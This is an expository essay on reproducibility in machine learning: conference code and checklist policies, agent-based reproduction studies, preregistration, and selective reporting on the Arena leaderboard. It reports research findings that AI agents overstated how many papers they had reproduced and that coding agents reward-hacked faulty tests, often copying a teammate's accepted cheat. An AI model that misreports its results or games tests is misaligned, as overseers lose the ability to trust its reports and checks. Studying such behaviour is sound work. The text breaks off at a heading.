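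The AEA's policy reduces this problem for some papers. Researchers who ran their own survey or experiment must also submit the questionnaire or participant instructions, so a reader can look for questions whose answers never appear in the paper. Franco and colleagues found missing outcomes in political science this way. But economists often use existing datasets with hundreds of variables, and a reader can't tell from a questionnaire which regressions they ran before choosing the ones to publish.

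## Checklists and code policies at machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their leading work at annual conferences instead of in journals. The best known are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, whose organisers have to decide on thousands of submissions at once. Unlike some economics journals, none of the three reruns authors' code before publication. They mostly encourage authors to share code, and NeurIPS also requires them to answer questions about their papers.

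### How code sharing grew

In a 2019 study, Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162 (64%), according to *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The failures are a reason to ask authors for code, though a good written description is often enough.

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes the reproducibility programme that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. The programme consisted of a code submission policy, a checklist for authors to complete when submitting a paper, and a challenge that invited researchers to reproduce published results.

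Authors now share code and data far more often than they did in 2014. Salunkhe and colleagues used an AI system to classify 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, and it found code and usable data for 77%.

It is unclear how much of this rise the programme caused. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) counted 56 working links to code in ICML papers from 2017, 153 from 2018 and 263 from 2019. The conference was also growing, and some older links have probably stopped working, but the increase seems to have begun before NeurIPS had a checklist.

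The shared code is often incomplete. Of the repositories linked from ICML papers in 2024, 95% had a file introducing the project, but only about half had a licence, without which other people may do little more than view and copy the code. Only 39.2% had one of the two standard files listing the software packages the code needs. NeurIPS has asked authors for these files since 2020, yet Wolter and Veeramacheneni found them no more often in its papers than in those of ICML or ICLR. The guidance does not seem to have made much difference, though they looked at the repositories as they stood in 2025, and some authors list their packages elsewhere.

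Missing package lists may matter less than they seem. When Salunkhe and colleagues had AI agents make 400 attempts to reproduce recent papers, software installation problems were the main cause of failure in only 24. Older code would probably be harder to install.

The reproducibility challenge predates the NeurIPS programme. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) traces it to ICLR 2018 and describes a University of Amsterdam course built around it. Conferences reward novelty, so researchers usually get little credit for repeating someone else's work. The organisers therefore arranged for a journal to publish the replication studies, and in December 2026 the challenge becomes an official NeurIPS track.

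NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) requires that a study first pass review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the study may report a successful or failed reproduction. The organisers recommend, but do not require, that authors share their code. Because volunteers choose which papers to examine, these studies can't show how often a typical paper reproduces, and most authors have little reason to expect that anyone will check their work.

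### What the conferences require in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) requires authors in its main track to complete a 16-question checklist, and rejects papers without review if the checklist is missing. It publishes the answers with the paper. Authors state, for example, whether they have reported error bars and explained how they chose the model's settings. They can answer "no" to most questions if they give a reason.

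Code is one of the optional items on the NeurIPS checklist. Under the checklist guidelines, NeurIPS accepts "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer and does not let reviewers reject a paper for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution. Every submission must still offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". For a new language model, that can be access to the model or instructions for building a similar one. For a new architecture, a full description may be enough.

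Reviewers don't have to open the supplementary files, where authors put their code. An author could therefore answer "yes" to the question about code, attach a program that doesn't run, and have the paper published without anyone noticing.

In its checklist, NeurIPS asks authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs left out of the paper. If they answer honestly, readers learn whether there were other attempts, but not what the researchers tried or found.

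ICML and ICLR ask for less. ICML encourages authors to submit code and says that whether code is available will count in the decision, but lets reviewers choose whether to look at it. For its 2027 conference, ICLR (2026) recommends but does not require a paragraph on reproducibility, as it did the year before. It does require authors to state how they used AI.

NeurIPS is much stricter in its track for evaluations and datasets, formerly called Datasets and Benchmarks. The call for papers (NeurIPS, 2026) requires authors to submit code if their main contribution is something other people will run, such as a benchmark suite or a software tool. Authors who introduce a new dataset must put it online where reviewers can get it without asking the authors for access, and describe it in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. NeurIPS can reject a paper without review if its authors don't comply.

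| Conference or track | Compulsory | Optional | If authors don't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, main track | Checklist; some way to reproduce or verify the results | Code and data | Rejection without review if the checklist is missing |
| NeurIPS, evaluations and datasets | The same, plus new datasets, their Croissant files, and code for tools and benchmark suites | Code for other papers | Rejection without review, or removal after acceptance |
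| ICML | No code requirement | Code | Lack of code may count against the paper |
| ICLR | Statement on AI use | Code and reproducibility statement | No stated penalty for missing code |

NeurIPS enforces the rules of its stricter track. It reports in its 2026 guidelines for the track's reviewers that it checked submissions after the deadline and rejected those that clearly lacked a valid Croissant file. Software also tests whether each dataset's link works and gives reviewers a report. A standard format makes these automatic checks possible, as it does for gene and protein databases.

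The rule on code is less consistent. In the call for papers, NeurIPS lists benchmark suites among the contributions that need code, but in the reviewing guidelines it only "strongly" encourages code for new benchmarks and tells reviewers to consider the author's reason for not supplying it. For software tools, NeurIPS tells reviewers to reject a paper without code unless the author has a convincing justification.

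The track also limits when authors may withhold data. According to NeurIPS's 2026 FAQ, authors may restrict access to sensitive data such as medical records, but only through an established procedure that is quick and open to a large section of the public. They may also keep a held-out test set private, so that nobody can train a model on the answers, as long as their main contribution is the public part of the dataset. If they haven't published the data by the deadline for final papers, NeurIPS may remove the paper from the proceedings.

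### Objections to compulsory code

One reason not to require code is that some results deserve publication even if few people can repeat them. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned to play Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself. Few laboratories could have afforded to repeat the training, but other researchers benefited from knowing that it was possible and roughly how it worked. Similarly, health authorities rely on clinical trials whose patient data are not public. Requiring code also makes little sense when a paper's contribution is a proof. On this view, conferences should treat code like an appendix, which authors may add to persuade sceptical reviewers.

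These are good arguments for exceptions, but they don't justify leaving the choice to every author. In Salunkhe and colleagues' classification of NeurIPS papers, 5% depended on materials outsiders could not get and another 5% were not empirical. A compulsory rule would mainly affect the 13% that released no code even though their data were public. Outsiders can also test a program like AlphaGo Zero by playing against it, without repeating the training. The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because regulators such as the FDA can examine a company's trials in confidence, while nobody has to do that for a conference paper.

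A second objection is that a successful rerun of the authors' code is weak evidence, because it repeats any mistake in the program. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, point out that a script can even recreate a table from numbers saved earlier, without running the experiment. Raff's approach, writing a new program from the paper's description, is a harder test because the new program is unlikely to contain the same mistake. The objection is a good reason not to stop at a rerun, but code is also useful to people who read it.

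Critics can also fairly complain that conferences adopted their policies without testing whether they work. Wolter and Veeramacheneni's comparison is close to a test, but it came years later and measured which files authors supplied, not whether their results reproduced. NeurIPS could run a better test, since it already runs randomised experiments on its review process every year. It could choose some submissions at random, tell their authors in advance that someone will run their code, and later compare how often results reproduce in those papers and in the rest.

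### Data leakage

Data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches a model during training, shows why it helps to read the code.

Suppose researchers want to predict a disease from the activity of 10,000 genes in 100 patients, but none of the genes is related to the disease. By chance, about 500 will appear related to it at the 5% significance level. The researchers use all 100 patients to pick the 20 most promising genes, and only then set some patients aside as a test set. Because the test patients helped to choose the genes, a model trained on the other patients will tend to score better than chance on the test set, but it will do no better than chance on new patients.

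Duplicates can have a similar effect. If a fifth of the scans in a test set also appear in the training data, a model that has memorized all of those scans and gets 70% of the others right will score 76%.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have counted hundreds of papers with leakage, but none of the 16 questions on NeurIPS's checklist mentions it. The closest one covers whether authors have described details such as how they split the data, and the researchers in the gene example could truthfully answer yes. Rerunning the code would not reveal the problem either, because it would pick the same genes and produce the same score. But someone reading the code could see that the researchers chose the genes before they split the patients, a detail they might well leave out of the paper.

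Kapoor, Narayanan and other researchers also wrote REFORMS, a checklist for scientists who use machine learning, which does cover leakage. Its questions may prompt careful authors to look for leakage, but authors who don't recognise it will answer wrongly in good faith. Some trial authors may have done the same when *The BMJ* asked whether they had registered their trials in advance.

### AI agents that try to reproduce papers

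Reviewers seldom have time to read and run a paper's code, but AI agents might do it for them. Several benchmarks test this. In CORE-Bench, an agent reruns released code that is already known to work. Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models have "effectively saturated" it. PaperBench is much harder because agents must replicate 20 ICML 2024 papers without the original code.

Neither benchmark shows how agents cope with the mixture of materials that authors release. For RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and sorted them by what the authors had released. For each paper, they fixed one result to reproduce, how close the agent had to get, and a computing budget. They chose the experiment that needed the least computing while supporting the paper's main claim. Four agents tried each paper once, and an agent scored zero if it copied its answer from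 the paper. A separate AI auditor traced the numbers the agents reported back to the runs that produced them.

| What the authors released | Share of NeurIPS 2025 papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data | 44% | 27% |
| Data only | 13% | 15% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best agent overall, did best in the first two groups and reproduced 12% in the third. Weighting its results by how common each kind of paper is would give a success rate of about 30% on the conference's papers with usable data.

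The other 70% may still be correct. In 76 of the 400 attempts, an agent followed the method faithfully but missed the published number. No human researchers tried to reproduce the same papers, so Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the failures came from the agent, random variation or the paper. Agents also tended to give up early, and the average failed attempt used only 29% of its computing budget. In 63 attempts, they wrote their own version of a method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers.

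Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the best current agents would probably do better. The results are more useful as evidence that released code helps, but the agents may have seen some of that code during training, which would inflate their scores on the papers that shared it.

The agents also overreported their successes. They reported 128 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes but had only 10. The auditor was imperfect, but it mostly agreed with human graders about which papers the agents had reproduced.

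A much larger effort took place in the summer of 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the research site AlphaXiv ran a challenge to reproduce the main claims of every ICML 2026 paper using coding agents. *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for the agents, explains that many papers come without code or are hard to reproduce. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people used agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, but counted only 266 (12%) as fully reproduced. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

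Some of those failures were the agents' fault. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Dong and colleagues describe a case where the organisers withdrew an accusation against a paper because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. The organisers rechecked every claimed falsification, and some authors confirmed errors and corrected their papers. Agents can find real mistakes, but a conference that rejected papers based only on agents' findings would punish some authors for the agents' errors.

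### Making an agent's check a condition of publication

A small conference, STAI-X 2026, has already made a reproducibility check compulsory. Dong and colleagues designed the procedure and used it on all 36 accepted papers. For every table and figure of results, authors provided the command to run, the expected output and any reason a full reproduction was impossible. An AI agent then inspected the code, ran what it could and drafted questions for the authors. Human reviewers decided which questions to send and whether the replies were good enough. The conference would not publish a paper until every problem was resolved.

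The agent checked 133 tables and figures, and 85 of the checks failed. In 68 of those cases, it judged that the authors did not need to act. A check can fail for acceptable reasons, such as private data or a full experiment that takes too long. Three of the 48 successful checks still raised a concern. The reviewers sent 20 questions about ten papers, on problems such as missing code and differences between the code and the paper. The authors fixed or explained every problem, but in some cases nobody confirmed that the result fully reproduced.

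MLSys, a conference on machine learning systems, used a similar procedure in 2026. For some papers, the agent reviewed training logs that the authors supplied instead of repeating the full training. These logs have the same weakness as the log files that some economics journals accept.

Authors can also influence an agent through their checklist answers. Dong and colleagues repeated their checks with blank checklists and found that the authors' answers affected which code the agent examined and whether it asked for corrections. The checklist is partly meant to guide the agent in this way, but an author could use it to steer the agent away from a problem. They cite a test of another system, which judged NeurIPS checklist answers against the paper. Rewording the explanations improved the evaluations even though the papers hadn't changed.

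### Whether large conferences could afford it

Running the agents would cost a large conference relatively little. Salunkhe and colleagues spent an average of $12.21 per attempt, most of it on computing time. At that price, one attempt at each of 20,000 submissions would cost about $244,000. If the agents in RECLAIM had used their whole budget instead of stopping early, computing time would have cost about $51 per attempt, or roughly $1 million for 20,000 submissions. Even that is probably too low, because RECLAIM used the cheapest suitable experiment from each paper and excluded any that needed more than 96 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

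Finding people to deal with what the agents report is harder. At STAI-X, reviewers had questions for authors about ten of the 36 papers. Salunkhe and colleagues started from 3,414 NeurIPS 2025 papers that were also available as preprints. If reviewers had questions about the same proportion of those, organisers would have to follow up on about 950 papers.

A conference could reduce this work by checking only the papers it accepts, as economics journals do. It would probably have time to check most of them before it opens. NeurIPS announced its 2026 decisions on 24 September, more than ten weeks before the conference opens on 6 December. The typical delay for verification at the *American Journal of Political Science* is shorter than that. Some papers would take longer, and a conference could publish those with a note that the check was unfinished.

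A sensible first step would be to check that every link works and that the code runs, since missing files caused most of the failures in economics and political science. NeurIPS already runs automatic checks on new datasets, and it could extend them to code without deciding whether agents can be trusted to judge a paper's claims.

Organisers would have to run the agents themselves, because NeurIPS doesn't let reviewers give submitted code to AI models it hasn't approved. In the evaluations and datasets track, reviewers can't use AI at all. These rules protect unpublished work, but they also forbid reviewers in that track to test a benchmark's code with an agent, even though NeurIPS expects them to verify that the code runs. Checking code after acceptance would largely avoid this conflict, because authors who plan to release their code have little reason to keep it confidential by then.

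## Preregistration of machine learning experiments

Rerunning a paper's code can't reveal the experiments its authors left out. To address this, some machine learning researchers have adopted preregistration from psychology since 2020, first in workshops and more recently in individual papers.

### Papers accepted before the results

In December 2020 NeurIPS hosted a workshop where reviewers judged papers that had no results. *The pre-registration experiment*, by the organisers Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), argued that the field mostly rewards authors for beating the best score on a benchmark, so they leave out negative results, which other groups then waste time rediscovering. Authors submitting to the workshop had to argue from theory or earlier evidence that their idea would work, and reviewers judged that argument and the plan for testing it. The organisers called this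 preregistration, though psychologists would call it a Registered Report.

They repeated the exercise in 2021. According to the workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, authors submitted proposals of up to five pages in September. Reviewers had a week to assess them, the organisers announced decisions in October, and authors had until early May to submit full papers with results. Reviewers were then to check that the authors had made a "good-faith attempt" to carry out their plans. The organisers welcomed negative results.

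Most authors in the first year probably completed their papers. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains 23 completed papers, including seven of the eight that authors had presented as talks. In the second year, the organisers accepted ten proposals, but the proceedings listed in dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* contain only three completed papers. The other seven teams may have published elsewhere or given up, since nothing obliged them to submit results. Because the ten proposals were public, readers could still see which ones had no results in the proceedings.

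Before the second round, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues called the first a "successful pilot study" in *The pre-registration workshop* and said they had received requests to repeat it. Those requests show that some researchers liked the format, but not that it made their results more reliable. Comparing how often registered and ordinary papers support their hypotheses, as Scheel and colleagues did in psychology, would provide much better evidence.

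### What a held-out test set already does

The standard objection to preregistration in machine learning is that the field already has a safeguard, the held-out test set. Researchers usually fit candidate models to training data, compare them on validation data, and measure the winner once on test data. The winner's test score is unbiased even if they tried a thousand models, because the test data played no part in the choice. A psychologist who tries twenty outcomes on one group of participants has no fresh data to check the chosen outcome against.

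The objection is strongest when someone else sets the problem and the measure of success and keeps the test answers secret, as in many competitions. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) argue for preregistration but accept that researchers have fewer choices to exploit on a standard benchmark. They also expect that a company using a model on new data every day will eventually notice if the model's test score overstated its performance.

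Many researchers have only one fixed dataset, however, and split it themselves. The safeguard then depends on their using the test set once. Suppose a team has 20 models, each of which would be right 80% of the time on unlimited data, and tries them all on the same 1,000 test examples. The standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

and if the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 82.4%. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the gain, but a team that reports only the best score will still appear to have made progress when it has made none.

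Researchers can also mislead readers by choosing an easier question, even if they use the test set only for the final evaluation. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting reposts on social media. A model that predicts whether a message will get at least ten reposts can be right almost 100% of the time, while a model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. The first score is high because few messages get ten reposts. If 2% do, a program that always answers "no" will be right 98% of the time. A team that tries both versions during training and publishes only the first will report a correct test score that gives a false impression of how predictable reposts are.

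Baselines, the older methods that a new one is compared with, cause a similar problem. Researchers often put more effort into tuning their own method than the baselines, and may choose weak baselines after seeing the scores. Testing every method on the same test set can't correct for this, because it measures each method as the researchers built it.

### Trying out a template

Hofman and colleagues wrote a short preregistration form in two parts. Before training any model, researchers complete the first part by stating the question, the outcome they want to predict, the information they will use to predict it, how they will prepare and split the data, the measure of success and the baselines. After choosing a final model but before opening the test set, they complete the second part by reporting the method, the training details, any earlier access to the test data and any changes from the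 first part. This lets them experiment freely with models while committing to the problem those models are supposed to solve.

The form doesn't ask how much tuning each baseline will get, so a team could name strong rivals in advance and still handicap them.

Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the preregistration form in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in American teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome questions and 24 possible predictors. Several needed reminders to commit to a definite plan. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, predicting either a category or a number, and others hadn't decided how to fill in missing answers. Hofman and colleagues think several students would otherwise have tried both versions and kept whichever worked better in training.

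One student had planned to replace missing values with the average, later decided that the most common value would be better, and kept to the plan anyway. That was stricter than necessary, because the second part of the form has space for declaring changes.

The researchers also asked what the students would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described adjusting the model and going back to the test data, although they had just used a form in the session that was designed to prevent this. Five of the six still saw benefits in preregistration, and four mentioned that it would discourage people from choosing outcomes or measures after seeing the results.

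These interviews support the claim that reusing test sets is a real temptation, but a study of six students with no comparison group can't show that the form makes results more reliable. The researchers were also there to prompt the students, which wouldn't happen with an online form. Jessica, one of the authors, wrote in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that the procedure is "still an honor system".

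Software can enforce part of a preregistration. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), on how models represent the physics of fluids, combined three preregistrations with locked test sets. For the second and third studies, a program refused to open the locked sets unless the researchers had committed the matching plan and left it unmodified, and each set was opened only once. The researchers amended the first plan seven minutes after committing it, before any evaluation, and declared the change.

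### Experiments with no test set

Researchers who study how AI agents behave might have a language model play an economic game or respond to a moral dilemma, then record what it does. A held-out test set does not help them, because the model's behaviour is the result and there are no correct answers to hold back. Vaccaro (2026) argues in the ICML paper *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that this research needs preregistration for the same reasons psychology does, and lists 31 choices that a researcher could adjust until the wanted result appears.

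| Part of the experiment | Choices a researcher could adjust |
|---|---|
| The model | Company, version, randomness settings, computing budget, whether to use a fine-tuned model |
| The agent's surroundings | Memory, tools, placement of instructions, number and roles of agents, timing of requests |
| The prompt | Wording, worked examples, length, retrieved documents, order of instructions |
| The design | Tasks, scenarios, number of runs in each condition |
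| The responses | How to code them, what to do about refusals, what counts as valid, when to retry |
| The analysis | Outcome measure, averaging, statistical test, adjustments, number of measures tested, exclusions |
| The paper | Which models and prompts to report, whether to present exploration as planned, whether to mention pilot studies |

Many of these choices have no obvious default. Psychologists also have to decide which participants to exclude, but they can't vary an experiment as easily as machine learning researchers, who can switch models or reword a prompt dozens of times in an afternoon.

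To show how much an experimenter's choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro ran every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 versions of the experiment in simulation. On the index Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the number, to above 1.

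A researcher could therefore pick versions showing that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor, or that they do the opposite. The researcher could even choose three models from different companies that agreed, and present the agreement as a robustness check.

The range doesn't measure bias in published work, since nobody knows how researchers choose among such versions. Some of it probably reflects real differences between models or questions, which would be worth reporting. Preregistering one of the 2,430 versions would give an unbiased result for that version but little information about the rest. Vaccaro accepts this and suggests registering a set of models and prompts, along with a rule for combining the results. The simulation supports this suggestion by showing that a researcher can run thousands of versions and report them all.

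Researchers who use Vaccaro's template are asked to give the exact model version, the date of access, all settings and the full text of every prompt. They also state their main outcome, their statistical test, and how they will handle refusals and garbled answers. If another model will grade the responses, they give its version and prompt too. If they plan to check robustness, they must list every variant in advance and report every result. The template allows a plan to branch, for example by making the questions harder if the model gets more than 90% right in a pilot, as long as the researchers write down the rule beforehand.

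The most useful addition is a history of the pilot work, in which researchers say how many prompts and models they tried before settling on the plan and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. They also confirm that they have not begun collecting data. Vaccaro wants conferences to encourage or require preregistration for such experiments, or at least to ask authors who didn't preregister to explain why.

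Vaccaro overstates the evidence that preregistration will work. The paper cites three psychology studies to show that it leads to smaller effects and more null results, but one of them, van den Akker and colleagues' matched comparison, found no difference in the share of positive results.

### When an experiment costs a dollar

Horton, Filippas and Manning, economists who use language models as simulated people, argued in 2023 that preregistration makes little sense for such work. Cost limits how often researchers can repeat an experiment on people, but when a simulated run costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be."

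Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, and the arithmetic supports this. A researcher looking for an effect that doesn't exist needs an average of 20 independent attempts to get a false positive at the 5% level. By Horton and colleagues' figures, 20 attempts would cost $20 and take ten minutes. Vaccaro also points out that medical researchers register systematic reviews, even though they could reanalyse the published studies as often as they liked.

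But a plan's date may not show that the researcher wrote it before seeing any results. Registering a clinical trial before the first patient enrols is meaningful because a trial takes years, and nobody can quietly run it once beforehand to see what happens. A researcher with a language model can try twenty prompts in a morning, register the one that worked, run it again and report only the last run. The plan would still have a genuine date, and the reported data would have been collected after it.

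Even that has some value. If the first result was luck, a fresh run will fail to repeat it 19 times in 20, unless the researcher keeps rerunning the plan until it succeeds. But if the prompt steered the model towards the wanted answer, the result will probably be the same every time, so Horton and colleagues are right that an ordinary date stamp is much weaker evidence here than in medicine. Vaccaro's pilot history partly helps, because an honest researcher who has to write "fifteen prompts" gives readers a reason for caution, though Vaccaro concedes that it won't stop a dishonest researcher.

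For *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), the researchers saved their plans in Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, then ran two pilot experiments and wrote both verdicts within about 15 minutes. They relied on Git's date stamps to prove that the plans came first. Hofman and colleagues had suggested this kind of record as an easier alternative to a registry, but someone who controls a Git repository can set a false date or rewrite its history. The dates are more convincing if an outside service recorded them at the time.

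For *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the researchers published a digital fingerprint of their plan, which lets readers check that a copy is unaltered. They acknowledge that only their own private repository records when they froze the plan, so readers can't check the date themselves.

Others use software to hold themselves to the plan. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the program that runs the experiment won't start if anyone has changed the protocol since it was committed. When one part of the experiment kept failing, the researchers wrote down a stopping rule before the fifth and final attempt, and then recorded the result as missing. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction, including those that failed, and its plan has dated amendments. Such records protect honest researchers from fooling themselves and make their papers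 easier to check, but they can't reveal an experiment that somebody ran earlier with different software.

### Waiting for the next model

The best way so far to ensure that researchers register an analysis before running it is to plan it for a model that hasn't been released yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes this for researchers who use language models as measuring tools, for example to classify thousands of documents. The researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the final analysis on the first qualifying model released. They can't have tried the analysis on that model beforehand unless they had early access to it.

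Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, which should have contained none. In the other, the models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days, where the second day was lower in calories about half the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted how often a combination that gave a false result on one model did not give one on the next. This happened in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In a preregistered test of their own method, six of the seven combinations that had given a false result on the previous model did not give one on the new model.

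The diary figure probably overstates how well the method works. The team counted a result as false if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time, and a model guessing at random on 100 pairs would do that about three times in ten. Some of the false results may therefore have been due to chance, which a second run on the old model could also have revealed. The review task has less of this problem because the correct answer was zero.

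Waiting for the next model also suits some questions better than others. A sound method of classifying documents should work on that model too. But if the question is how one particular model behaves, a different result on its successor doesn't show that the first result was wrong.

### Seventeen experiments on cheating

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on particular models to find out whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. The agents wrote code for problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. They were told not to get around the tests, for instance by writing code that just returned the expected answer. An honest agent could fail the test or report it as faulty.

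In most of the experiments, agents could see what their teammates had submitted. In one experiment, 44% of agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated when the record of submissions contained no cheats, and 96% cheated when it contained a single cheat marked as accepted.

Before each experiment, Vaid saved a protocol in the project's repository. It fixed the design, the number of agents, the main outcome, the comparisons and the analysis code, and gave a predicted range for each result. Predicting a range can be a more severe test than predicting only that one group will cheat more than another.

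Because the experiments were cheap to run, Vaid could follow up a surprising result with another registered experiment, whereas a researcher working with people might have had to leave the question for another paper. In one experiment, an honest agent's note in the shared record had almost no effect on cheating. In another, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. The message appeared in a different place in each experiment, but only the first experiment also marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid then registered a third experiment that varied both factors. After a chat warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the record had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat carried no label.

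Vaid also reported results that didn't fit the main finding. The first 14 experiments all used gpt-5.6-luna. When Vaid tried other models, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

Vaid discloses the main departures from a simple registered design. Vaid dated any amendments made during an experiment and recorded the reasons in the protocol. After the first experiment, Vaid revised the cheating detector because only 78% of the submissions it flagged were cheats. The most dramatic figure, that seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119, comes from pooling several experiments. Vaid acknowledges planning that analysis after the experiments were over, and treats the registered tests within each experiment as the confirmatory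 results.

Readers can't yet check most of this. Vaid will release the protocols only when the article is published, so for now the evidence that they came first is Vaid's own account. The count of 20,111 agents also leaves out pilot sessions, though Vaccaro's template would have required a history of them. An outside registry could have dated the protocols and kept them private until publication.

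## Company tests of AI models and the results they leave out

In AI, the closest equivalent to an unpublished clinical trial is a test that a company runs on its own model and never reports. Companies test their models constantly, partly to choose which version to release and partly to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm. They publish some of the results, and outsiders seldom have a list of the rest. However, researchers counted many of the private tests run on one public ranking.

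### Private tests on a public ranking

Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, taking into account the strength of its opponents. By May 2025 the site, then called LMArena, had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, by its own count.

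Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of 2 million of these contests. They found that some companies had tested several versions of a model under anonymous names and then published only the score of the version they preferred. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, when it was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten that Google tested in the same period. Meta had another 16 in Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

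The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* repeats the figure of 27 without naming the company, and adds that the one model the company made public ranked second. In *Our Response*, Arena's operators disputed several of the paper's other figures but not the figure of 27. Some of the paper's researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

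The operators denied favouring anyone. They said their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. They also said they had tested nine versions for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism, but readers of the ranking still couldn't see how many versions a company had tried before publishing one score.

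### How much the best of 27 scores exaggerates

Every score contains error, because a different set of voters would have produced a slightly different number. If all 27 versions were equally good and their errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest score would be, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the true value. This advantage grows slowly with the number of versions, from 1.5 standard deviations for ten to about 2.25 for 50.

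Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena, which scored them 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of about 21 points. If those margins are 95% confidence intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high. Four other models ranked between the two copies, which were 17 points apart, so an extra 22 points could lift a model several places.

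Arena objected that the two confidence intervals overlap and that the 17-point gap is ordinary statistical noise. Arena is right, since two identical models would typically differ by about 12 points. But a company that publishes only its best score benefits from that noise.

The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues write that testing ten versions raised the best score in their simulation by about 100 points, but they also write that testing 20 raised it by about 50. These figures can't rest on the same assumptions, because the gain increases with the number of versions. The first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between scores, and the second implies about 27. Arena complained that the researchers had chosen the variation arbitrarily, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

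Arena's estimate is closer to the result of the experiment with identical copies than it first appears. A gain of 11 points from 50 tests implies a standard error of about 5 points, and standard errors shrink as votes accumulate. If each copy received about 1,000 votes, tripling that number would cut the standard error from 11 points to about 6, and the best of 50 copies would gain about 14 points. An exaggeration of 10 to 25 points therefore seems much more likely than one of 100, at least for versions of equal quality.

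Real versions differ in quality, though, so the best score is partly luck and partly a sign of a better model. If the versions' true quality also varies normally, with standard deviation *q*, and the error has standard deviation *e*, the average exaggeration for the best of 27 is

2*e*² / √(*q*² + *e*²)

With an error of 11 points, this gives:

| Standard deviation of true quality | Best score's lead over the average version | Real improvement | Exaggeration |
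|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 15 points | 37 | 24 | 13 |
| 30 points | 64 | 56 | 8 |

The more the versions really differ, the larger the winner's lead and the smaller the share of it that comes from luck. An outsider would need the scores of the other 26 versions to work out which row applies, and the company has no duty to publish them. Singh and colleagues also submitted two *different* versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is probably too wide to be all noise, but part of it could easily be noise.

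Arena argued that helping companies find their best model is a good thing, which is a fair argument when the chosen model is really better. But a company that submits 27 versions can overtake a rival that has slightly better models and submits only one. The winning version may also appeal to Arena's voters without being better at other work.

### What Arena changed

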